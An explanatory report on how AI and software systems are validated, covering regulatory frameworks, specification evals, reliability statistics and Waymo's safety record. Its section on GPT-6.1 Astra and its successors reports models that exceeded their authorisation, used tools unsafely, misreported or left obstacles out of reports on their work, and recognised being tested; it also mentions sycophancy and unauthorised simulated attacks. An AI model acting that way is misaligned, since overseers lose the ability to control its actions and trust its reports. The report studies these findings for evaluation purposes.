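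External validity is the extent to which a result carries over to other people, places and times. One well-known failure was a model that Epic, an American maker of hospital record systems, sold to score inpatients' risk of developing sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In its documentation, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

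*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model would have raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. About one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis.

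Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. A different alert threshold would have changed the number of missed patients, but not the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Sepsis can also be defined in several ways, which is a more serious complication. If Epic and the Michigan team counted different patients as having it, part of the gap between their results comes from the definition and only part from the change of hospital. Both are reasons for a hospital to run its own test before deciding whether to switch on the alerts.

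### Two official approaches

The European Union and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both base rules or guidance for AI on how it is used. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. Regulators look for it in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If a brochure promises that an AI claims agent "settles claims without staff", the provider cannot later rely on a manual that requires a claims handler.

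Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a handler might approve forty recommendations without opening a file. The Act requires these providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are set in advance and suit the intended purpose, but it lets them choose the thresholds.

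The Act entered into force in August 2024, but these duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so an agent that reviews household claims probably falls outside it. The insurer could still use the Act's definitions when it plans its trial.

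The FDA's framework is narrower, covering AI that produces evidence for decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of medicines. The agency published it as a draft for comment in January 2025, titled *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. FDA guidance does not bind companies, even in final form. The draft uses "credibility" to mean trust, based on collected evidence, in a model's performance for a particular use.

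A company following the draft starts with the question it wants to answer. It then defines the model's context of use, which covers what the model will do and how its output will combine with other evidence. From this it assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Next, the company writes a plan for showing that the model is credible, carries it out, and documents the results and any departures from the plan. It then decides whether the model is adequate for that context. If it isn't, the company can gather more evidence, reduce the model's influence or change the context of use.

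Two examples in the draft show why influence matters. In one, a model alone decides which people in a drug trial can go without 24-hour monitoring for a life-threatening side effect, so both its influence and the consequences of an error are high. In the other, a model checks how full vials of an injected medicine are. Errors could again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures the volume independently, which lowers the model's influence and therefore the risk.

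Under the FDA's method, the insurer would consider two cases, one in which a handler reaches an independent view and a riskier one in which the handler mostly follows the agent's recommendation. But a context of use describes what the company plans, and handlers may drift from the first case into the second unintentionally. The EU's category of foreseeable misuse covers that drift. The insurer could use the FDA's method to decide how much evidence it needs, and the EU's to decide which unplanned uses to include in the trial.

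### Models without a single purpose

Both approaches are harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which people use to write poems, fix software and ask about medical symptoms. Such a model has no single set of users or operating conditions, and it has no operational profile until people start using it. Validating it for every purpose would require testing it for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

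The insurer can limit its validation to the agent it has built and the claims it receives, and treat the model developer's tests as evidence from a supplier. The developer has no particular claimants in mind, so it can instead specify how the model should behave across all uses and test whether it does. Several developers now publish behaviour specifications for this purpose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as its formal framework for model behaviour. The specification covers matters such as honesty, sensitive topics and whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

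*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how well its models follow its Model Spec. The researchers divided the Model Spec into 225 clauses and used language models to help write 596 prompts, each with a short note on what would count as compliance. At least one researcher reviewed each prompt. GPT-5 Thinking then graded every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

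The best-scoring model was therefore also the grader, and it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The researchers limited this risk by checking the notes against sample responses that people had labelled. Guo and Wolfe also say that some of the improvement was expected, because OpenAI changed the specification after training the older models. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such cases occur in real use. The test has fewer than three prompts per clause, all text-only and most of them simple, so the 87% score does not estimate how often GPT-5.4 Thinking behaves as intended for its users. Comparisons between models on the same section of the specification are more informative.

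In *SpecEval*, a similar check by outside researchers, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications. One model generated prompts to test each statement, the model under test responded, and another model judged the response. The researchers focused mainly on cases where the judge came from the same developer as the model under test. If that judge finds a violation, the developer can't easily blame an outsider's reading of its rules. By this measure, they found inconsistencies of up to 20%. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should report such results themselves and explain how they make models follow their specifications.

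A high score for following a behaviour specification would still leave part of validation undone. In one of OpenAI's prompts, a developer has restricted a chatbot to a single haiku per response, and a user asks for three romantic haikus. The compliant answer is one haiku. That answer is right if the intended purpose is the developer's, but it gives the user less than they needed. Testing adherence to a specification is therefore closer to verification than to validation, but it can still expose faults. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree with users), which *SpecEval* cites as a departure from the company's own specification.

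### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not stay within the authority that users had given it. It was due in October and was meant to do more complex work with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also cited the way the model reported its work to users. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

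Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. It had also become less prone to give up when a task became difficult, which was an improvement. The two findings may be connected. If a document is missing, a claims agent that keeps going is useful when it searches the file again, but a problem when it telephones the claimant's neighbour. A test that measured only whether tasks were finished would not distinguish between these behaviours.

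The decision shows that a developer can treat limits on authority as a condition of release, even for a more capable model. Jain's published remarks give no figure for "the bar", so it is harder to say how strict the condition was. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 earlier in the year, although its system card reported that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. A company may reasonably become stricter as its models gain more dangerous abilities. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed its standard or GPT-6.1 Astra did worse against the old one.

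Results on staying within scope also depend on the tasks tested. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulated tests, Mint reports. Both findings can be true, because one model may respect limits more often than another in everyday programming but less often in security work. A single score for "staying within scope" would therefore mislead anyone whose work differs from the test.

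OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as a model for complex professional projects. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how far a model acts as people intend. But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes good results harder to interpret.

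The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show how much OpenAI improved on the version it shelved. The behaviour still matters to the insurer, because if the agent could not open a surveyor's report and recommends refusal without saying so, the handler has no reason to look for the report. The insurer can test for this by removing a document from some of the trial files and counting how often the agent tells the handler that something is missing.

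## How much does a record of successful operation prove?

In the insurer's first trial, a handler accepted 197 of the agent's 200 recommendations. A failure rate of 1.5% fits that record best, but an agent with a higher rate could have produced it by luck. The insurer therefore needs an upper bound, the highest failure rate that is plausible given this record.

### The rule of three

The calculation is simplest for a perfect record. Suppose the agent fails on each claim with probability p, and one result does not affect the next. It then gets through n claims without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians stop treating a value of p as plausible once this probability drops to 5%:

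(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If the agent had handled all 200 claims acceptably, the insurer could say with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate was below about 1.5%. Safety engineers use the same arithmetic. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from an annex to IEC 61508. For software allowed to fail on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 demands, the table requires 3,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence. For 99% confidence it requires 4,600, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

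The agent in fact failed three times, so the insurer has to find the value of p at which the chance of three or fewer failures is 5%, which is about 3.8%. At that rate, the chances of exactly 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures in 200 claims are roughly 0.04%, 0.3%, 1.3% and 3.4%, which add up to 5%. The true failure rate could therefore be two and a half times the observed rate.

The insurer can also work backwards from a limit. It wanted the agent to refuse no more than 1% of valid claims, and the number of valid claims it needs to try depends on how many the agent wrongly refuses:

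| Wrongful refusals in the trial | 95% upper bound | Valid claims needed to support the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 775 |

Splitting a record into categories weakens it further. All three failures in the first trial were among its ten storm claims, and the upper bound on the failure rate for three failures in ten is about 61%. For the other 190 claims, which produced no failures, it is 1.6%. The trial is decent evidence about leaks and thefts but almost no evidence about how often the agent might fail on storm claims.

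The 95% means that if the insurer calculated such a bound for many different agents, the bound would be correct for at least 95% of them. That does not make it 95% likely that this agent's failure rate is below 3.8%. If nearly every agent on the market were poor, most of those with good records might be poor agents that had been lucky. To calculate a probability for its own agent, the insurer also has to state what it believed about the agent's failure rate before the trial.

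### An even chance of doubling the record

Bayesian statistics starts from such a prior belief and updates it with the results, as the Beta calculation did for the agent's success rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used this method to estimate how long a program will keep working after t₀ hours without failure.

They assumed that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour, so that it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). To represent an observer who knows nothing, they gave every possible value of λ the same weight beforehand. After t₀ failure-free hours, the weight on each value is t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. Averaging the chance of survival over these weights gives

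P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. The observer can be 95% sure only that it will run for another 53 hours without failing.

Starting from a uniform prior for the success rate, 200 claims in a row with acceptable results would give the next claim a 201/202 probability of an acceptable result, or 99.5%. But the probability that the next 200 would all be acceptable is 201/401, or just over 50%.

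An insurer may be able to accept that, but an aircraft maker cannot. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. A system that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. Yet an observer with no prior belief would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance that the next billion would also be failure-free.

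Littlewood and Strigini admit that assuming complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also consider an observer who has some faith in the developers' methods. In one of their examples, this observer wants to be 50% confident that the program will last a million hours, but is prepared to test it for only 1,000. The observer must already be 45.8% confident of this before the test, because the 1,000 hours raise that confidence only to 50%.

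### Repairing faults along the way

When a program fails, developers usually find the fault, repair it and carry on testing, so the program improves as the record grows. Reliability growth models use the times between failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is.

Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to test data from a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total test time was 6,380 (their table gives no units), and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 288.8. After the 130th failure, the total was 74,364 and the estimate was 1,054.1. Test time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold.

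The likely reason is that faults which cause frequent failures appear early, and developers remove them. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight software with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of a program that just met the target would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

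They then checked whether repairs would shorten the wait, using six programs from an earlier experiment. One of these failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after its sixth. If that improvement continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

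Testing faster than real time can help when a system handles few cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. The insurer could run thousands of old claims through its agent overnight. But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody must also decide whether each answer was correct. If a handler needs 20 minutes per file, checking 3,000 results takes 1,000 hours.

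Another response is to require less reliability from the software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, which Littlewood and Strigini describe, never let designers assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, so the plant needs other protection as well. A second program offers less protection than one might expect. In experiments, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. So if two claims agents each fail on 2% of claims, we can't assume that both will fail on only 0.04%, the rate for independent failures.

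### Are software failures random?

All these calculations treat failure as a matter of chance, which Daniels and Tudor think is usually a mistake. Metal parts corrode and wear out, but ordinary software fails whenever circumstances trigger one of its faults. Ladkin and Littlewood, whose work they criticise, reply that nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, so the failures look random to an observer.

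Daniels and Tudor give the counterexample of a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times, then the counter returns to zero and the output is wrong. Just before that, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.005%, although the next run is certain to fail. For similar reasons, they deny that a million copies running for an hour are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. None of the million copies would run long enough to reveal a fault that takes two hours to develop.

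The counter is a good reason to check what a system remembers before applying the formula. This objection has little force if the claims agent starts each file afresh. A language model's answers also do involve random draws. The assumption that one result does not affect the next is still doubtful, because claims arrive in clusters. Two hundred claims from one flooded estate may repeat the same few problems, so the insurer learns less from them than from 200 unrelated claims.

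### Driving to a conclusion

In 2016 the research organisation RAND published a much-cited estimate of how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses it as a point of comparison. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That distance comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the drivers' rate. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take over 12 years to cover it.

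Any large fleet will probably have some deaths. RAND's method then required almost 5 billion miles of driving to show a death rate 20% lower than human drivers'.

These figures don't account for anything the developer did before the cars were on the road. A Bayesian calculation can include that work, but it normally requires a complete prior, with a weight for every possible failure rate. Nobody has grounds for that much detail, and statisticians often choose the prior's shape to make the mathematics easy. When the record contains few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on that choice.

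### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which requires much less. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "there is a 50% chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and CBI finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. If the assessor's statement is right, the true conclusion can be no worse.

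Let ε be the failure rate that the developers aimed for, θ the prior confidence that they achieved it, and p the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The least favourable prior behind this formula allows only two failure rates. It assigns θ, the probability that the system meets the developers' goal, to ε, the worst rate that still meets it. It assigns the remaining probability to a rate just above p because, of all the rates that would make the claim false, that one is the most likely to produce the successful record seen so far.

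Suppose the insurer wants 95% confidence that its agent makes some serious error on fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims, and its goal was 1 in 10,000. The number of failure-free trials it needs depends on its prior confidence in the goal:

| Prior confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| No prior, classical method | 3,000 |

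In the 50% case, an agent is equally likely beforehand to err on 1 claim in 10,000 or on 1 in 1,000. Its chance of getting through 3,270 claims without an error is 72% at the lower rate and 3.8% at the higher one. After an error-free record of that length, the lower rate is 19 times as likely as the higher one, which is a probability of 95%.

For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues used a goal of one-hundredth as many deaths as human drivers cause. If an assessor were 90% confident beforehand that the cars met this goal, 69 million miles without a death would show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's figure of 275 million. At 10% confidence, it would take 476 million miles. No record, however long, could support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that the cars are safer than that.

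### Earning the prior

With a prior of 90%, the insurer needs over 2,000 fewer trials than with the classical method, so it will be tempted to find grounds for one. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and seeing how many turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. They also give weight to failure-free simulation and to simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop.

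Success on past projects is limited evidence that a new product will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini apply the Beta formula to development methods. If all n products built with a method have succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes would justify 90% confidence in the ninth product. But a "success" here means a product with a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and confirming that for each of the eight would take about 30,000 failure-free trials. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and they know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

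The insurer's payment program blocks any payment above 5,000 pounds, and engineers can prove that it does, so 90% confidence that no payment will exceed that limit seems modest. The insurer has no comparable evidence for 90% confidence that the agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1 in 10,000 valid claims. It should also set its prior before the trial, using other evidence, or it will count the trial's successes twice.

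### False caution

Assuming a worse error rate can make the result more optimistic. Suppose the insurer is 50% confident that its agent meets the goal, and a cautious manager assigns the other 50% to an error rate of 1 claim in 100. Then 296 failure-free trials are enough for 95% confidence, instead of 3,270. An agent that bad would almost certainly have failed within 296 claims, so a perfect record nearly rules it out. But the manager's assumption ignores the possibility of an error rate just above 1 in 1,000, which would still give the agent a 74% chance of a perfect record.

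The least favourable prior also depends on the question, which Zhao and colleagues consider easy to overlook. Suppose that after 3,270 perfect trials the insurer asks how many errors to expect in future. The expected number is now highest if the doubtful half of its belief is placed on an error rate of about 1 in 2,000, because an agent with that rate is still quite likely to have a perfect record and will make a fair number of errors later. With this prior, the insurer would expect 1.85 errors per 10,000 claims, compared with 1.45 under the earlier prior. But the new prior would also make it 100% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, because both rates the prior allows are below that.

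A single failure greatly increases the number of miles CBI requires. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, after one death. A uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, and CBI with 90% prior confidence requires 3.88 billion. CBI requires more because the assessor's statement leaves open an extreme possibility, that the favourable 90% describes a car so safe that it kills once in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate they allowed. One death makes such a car almost unbelievable, so most of the prior confidence is lost. An assessor who could justify a less extreme lower limit would need fewer miles.

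### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the largest published record against which to try these ideas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its own analysis compares them with human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
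|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and Waymo's researchers adjusted them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also raised the human injury rate, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This adjustment is the most open to challenge, but without it the human rate would fall to about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

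Chance is not a plausible explanation either. The injury rate is based on about 180 crashes, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles by the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses. For serious injuries, the published differences imply about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. As with the claims agent, three failures give an upper bound of 7.75/n, which here is 0.03 per million miles, still about a seventh of the human rate.

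The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo counted 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against 404 expected from human drivers, and 7 involving pedestrians, against 93. The reduction was proportionally much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169. Waymo's earlier analysis of its first 56.7 million driverless miles also found 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

Waymo has an interest in its cars being found safe, although it reports its crashes to the federal regulator and publishes a list of those it counted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, separately compared Waymo with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The comparison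 still relied on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily.

The IIHS result depends on a judgement about which crashes to count. Robotaxi companies must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that these made up 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles. If the share was similar for Waymo alone, counting every scrape would have given it about 5.8 crashes per million miles, more than the human drivers had. Injury crashes depend less on such judgements, and the IIHS found that Waymo's rate of these was 81% lower than that of human drivers. For all police-reportable crashes, the difference varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco.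 In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared only with recent models that had driver-assistance features, which suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

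Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same city streets. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and says it uses other methods to decide whether its cars are ready. At first it had to, because driverless cars had no record yet.

Some narrower claims still lack enough data. Waymo's page lists 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles without one. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. The page lists the same 100% reduction for Los Angeles, where the cars had driven 67.1 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.045 against a benchmark of 0.15, so the improvement is well supported. Across all five areas, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared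 with 13 expected at the benchmark rate, but the difference is not statistically significant.

A lower death rate is the hardest to prove. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal events in 271.3 million miles. Even without a death, that distance would have fallen just short of RAND's 275 million, and there has been at least one death. The Arizona news report *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after an oncoming car hit him and drove off. With one death, the upper bound is 1.75 per 100 million miles, higher than the national rate of 1.09. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough comparison for city taxis. The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but only if deaths make up a similar share of serious crashes for Waymo as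 for human drivers.

The record also cannot support a claim about freeways, because the human benchmark leaves them out. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway service in November 2026 after the company's cars repeatedly drove into restricted areas such as construction zones.

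## When does past operation stop being evidence about the future?

Waymo's record on city streets is little help in predicting how its cars will behave on freeways, and every operating record is similarly limited. The insurer can use its agent's past results to estimate future failures only if the agent stays the same, new claims resemble the old ones, the results are reasonably independent, and someone recorded the failures correctly. Any of these assumptions can fail without making the record look worse.

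### How a good record goes out of date

Suppose an insurer's AI agent has handled 3,000 claims without a serious error. By the rule of three, the insurer can be 95% confident that the agent's rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000. If the supplier then replaces the language model, the insurer can no longer rely on that bound, because the new model may misread a clause that the old one read correctly, even if it is better on average.

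Now suppose the model stays the same, but the insurer starts to cover home batteries. Battery claims soon make up 5% of the total, and the agent gets 20% of them badly wrong because it confuses fire damage with manufacturing defects. These errors alone amount to 1% of all claims (0.05 × 0.20), ten times the bound the insurer calculated. The old bound may well have been correct for the old claims.

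Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in. The same operating system, for example, is much more reliable at some sites than at others. In 1993 they knew of no way to measure how much stress an environment puts on software, so a test result from one environment could not be used to predict reliability in another.

### A new version or a new city

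The insurer would waste evidence if it discarded its old record after every change. Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) so that an old record can count in part. The assessor also has to state φ, their confidence that the change has not increased the failure rate.

As before, θ is the prior confidence that the old version meets its goal ε, and p is the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After m failure-free trials of the old version and n of the new one, let

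G = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁺ⁿ

The assessor's confidence that the new version's failure rate is no higher than p is then at least about

G / [G + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᵐ⁺ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The last term represents the doubt about the change. It contains n but not m, so only trials of the new version can reduce it. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the method cannot guarantee any confidence.

Suppose the insurer was 90% confident that its old agent made serious errors on fewer than 1 in 10,000 claims, and after 830 failure-free trials it was 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. The table shows how many failure-free trials of a new version the insurer needs to reach the same conclusion. It also gives Zhao and colleagues' figures for a self-driving car that has driven 69 million miles without a death.

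| Confidence that the change is no worse | New claims for the insurer | New miles for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 240 | 19 million |
| 80% | 2,190 | 170 million |

If the insurer is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs more trials of the new version than the 830 it needed for the old. Its prior confidence of 90% applied only to the old version, and it has said only that the new one is probably no worse. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 20% on a combination in which the old version almost never failed and the new one fails slightly too often. Old trials cannot count against this combination, because an almost perfect old version would have passed them all. A longer old record can even increase the number of new trials needed. With 10,000 old trials instead of 830, the insurer would need about 2,990 new ones. If it has separate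 grounds for 90% confidence in the new version, it would do better to set the old record aside and run 830 trials of the new version.

An assessor may have such grounds when only the environment has changed. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer operation in the same city. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, which they take as support for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80% prior confidence that the car meets its goal in each season, and calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones.

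Even that exchange rate may be too generous. The paper reports 84.4% confidence after 200 summer scenarios with no winter record, but the basic CBI formula guarantees only 82.7%. The paper leaves changes to the car itself for future work.

Comparing seasons this way requires knowing which cases are hard and how common they are. The insurer could show that summer brings fewer storm claims, the kind its agent handles worst, but it cannot do the same for battery claims because it does not know how often the agent fails on them.

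The insurer has an advantage over a car maker, because it can run a new model on old files that handlers have already settled. These runs count as trials of the new version, provided nobody used the same files to adjust it. They provide no evidence about kinds of claims that the files don't include.

Before the insurer assigns, say, 99% confidence to the claim that the new model is no worse than the old one, it should look for reasons the claim might be mistaken. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call these reasons "defeaters" in a set of safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, one of which covers changes over time. Some defeaters contradict the claim, such as a finding that the new model refuses more valid storm claims. Others weaken the evidence for it, such as a finding that the supplier compared the models only on written questions when half of the agent's mistakes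 come from photographs.

### Small steps

Engineers often try to keep an old record relevant by making only small changes at a time. Littlewood and Strigini set out the argument for conventional products. Designers replace a part that has proved weak, test the new part, and show that it makes the whole product more reliable. If each version then runs long enough to build its own record, a series of such steps could make an ordinary product extremely dependable.

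The argument can fail even for mechanical products, because reinforcing one part may shift the strain to another that cannot bear it. It is weaker still for software. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems stop improving after a long history of repairs, when a repair has become as likely to add a fault as to remove one. There is also no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They see running the program for a long time without a failure as the only way to gain confidence that a repair added no new fault.

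They would trust stepwise improvement only if designers keep the interactions between parts simple and well understood, for instance by running separate functions on separate hardware. The insurer's payment program meets this condition, but the language model does not, because retraining can change all of its parameters at once. Even adding a sentence about storm damage to the agent's instructions may affect how it handles theft claims.

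### What the record leaves out

During the trial, a handler checked every recommendation. In ordinary use, the insurer may learn of a wrongful refusal only when the claimant complains. If one in four wrongly refused claimants complains, the complaint rate is a quarter of the failure rate. If n valid claims produce no complaints, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 12/n instead of 3/n.

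Even a complete count of failures can mislead if it omits their type. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that either lets a self-driving car proceed or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They compare an assessor who knows which type of failure occurred with one who knows only that the monitor failed.

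In the example, both assessors are initially 90% confident that the monitor fails on fewer than about 1 in 9 billion decisions. It makes roughly 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. The assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to get back to 95% confidence in the same limit. The assessor who doesn't know the type calculates that about a thousandth as many would be enough. Both use the least favourable prior their method allows, so the second assessor's conclusion appears cautious, but it is dangerously optimistic.

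The difference arises because a good system may almost never fail in one particular way. Suppose a good claims agent makes a serious error on 1 claim in 10,000, but nearly all of its errors are wrongful payments, and it wrongly refuses only one claim in a billion. A bad agent makes a serious error on 1 claim in 1,000, always a wrongful refusal. The bad agent is 10 times as likely as the good one to make a serious error on a given claim, but a million times as likely to refuse it wrongly. An insurer that logged a wrongful refusal only as "one error" would therefore greatly underestimate how strongly it suggests a bad agent.

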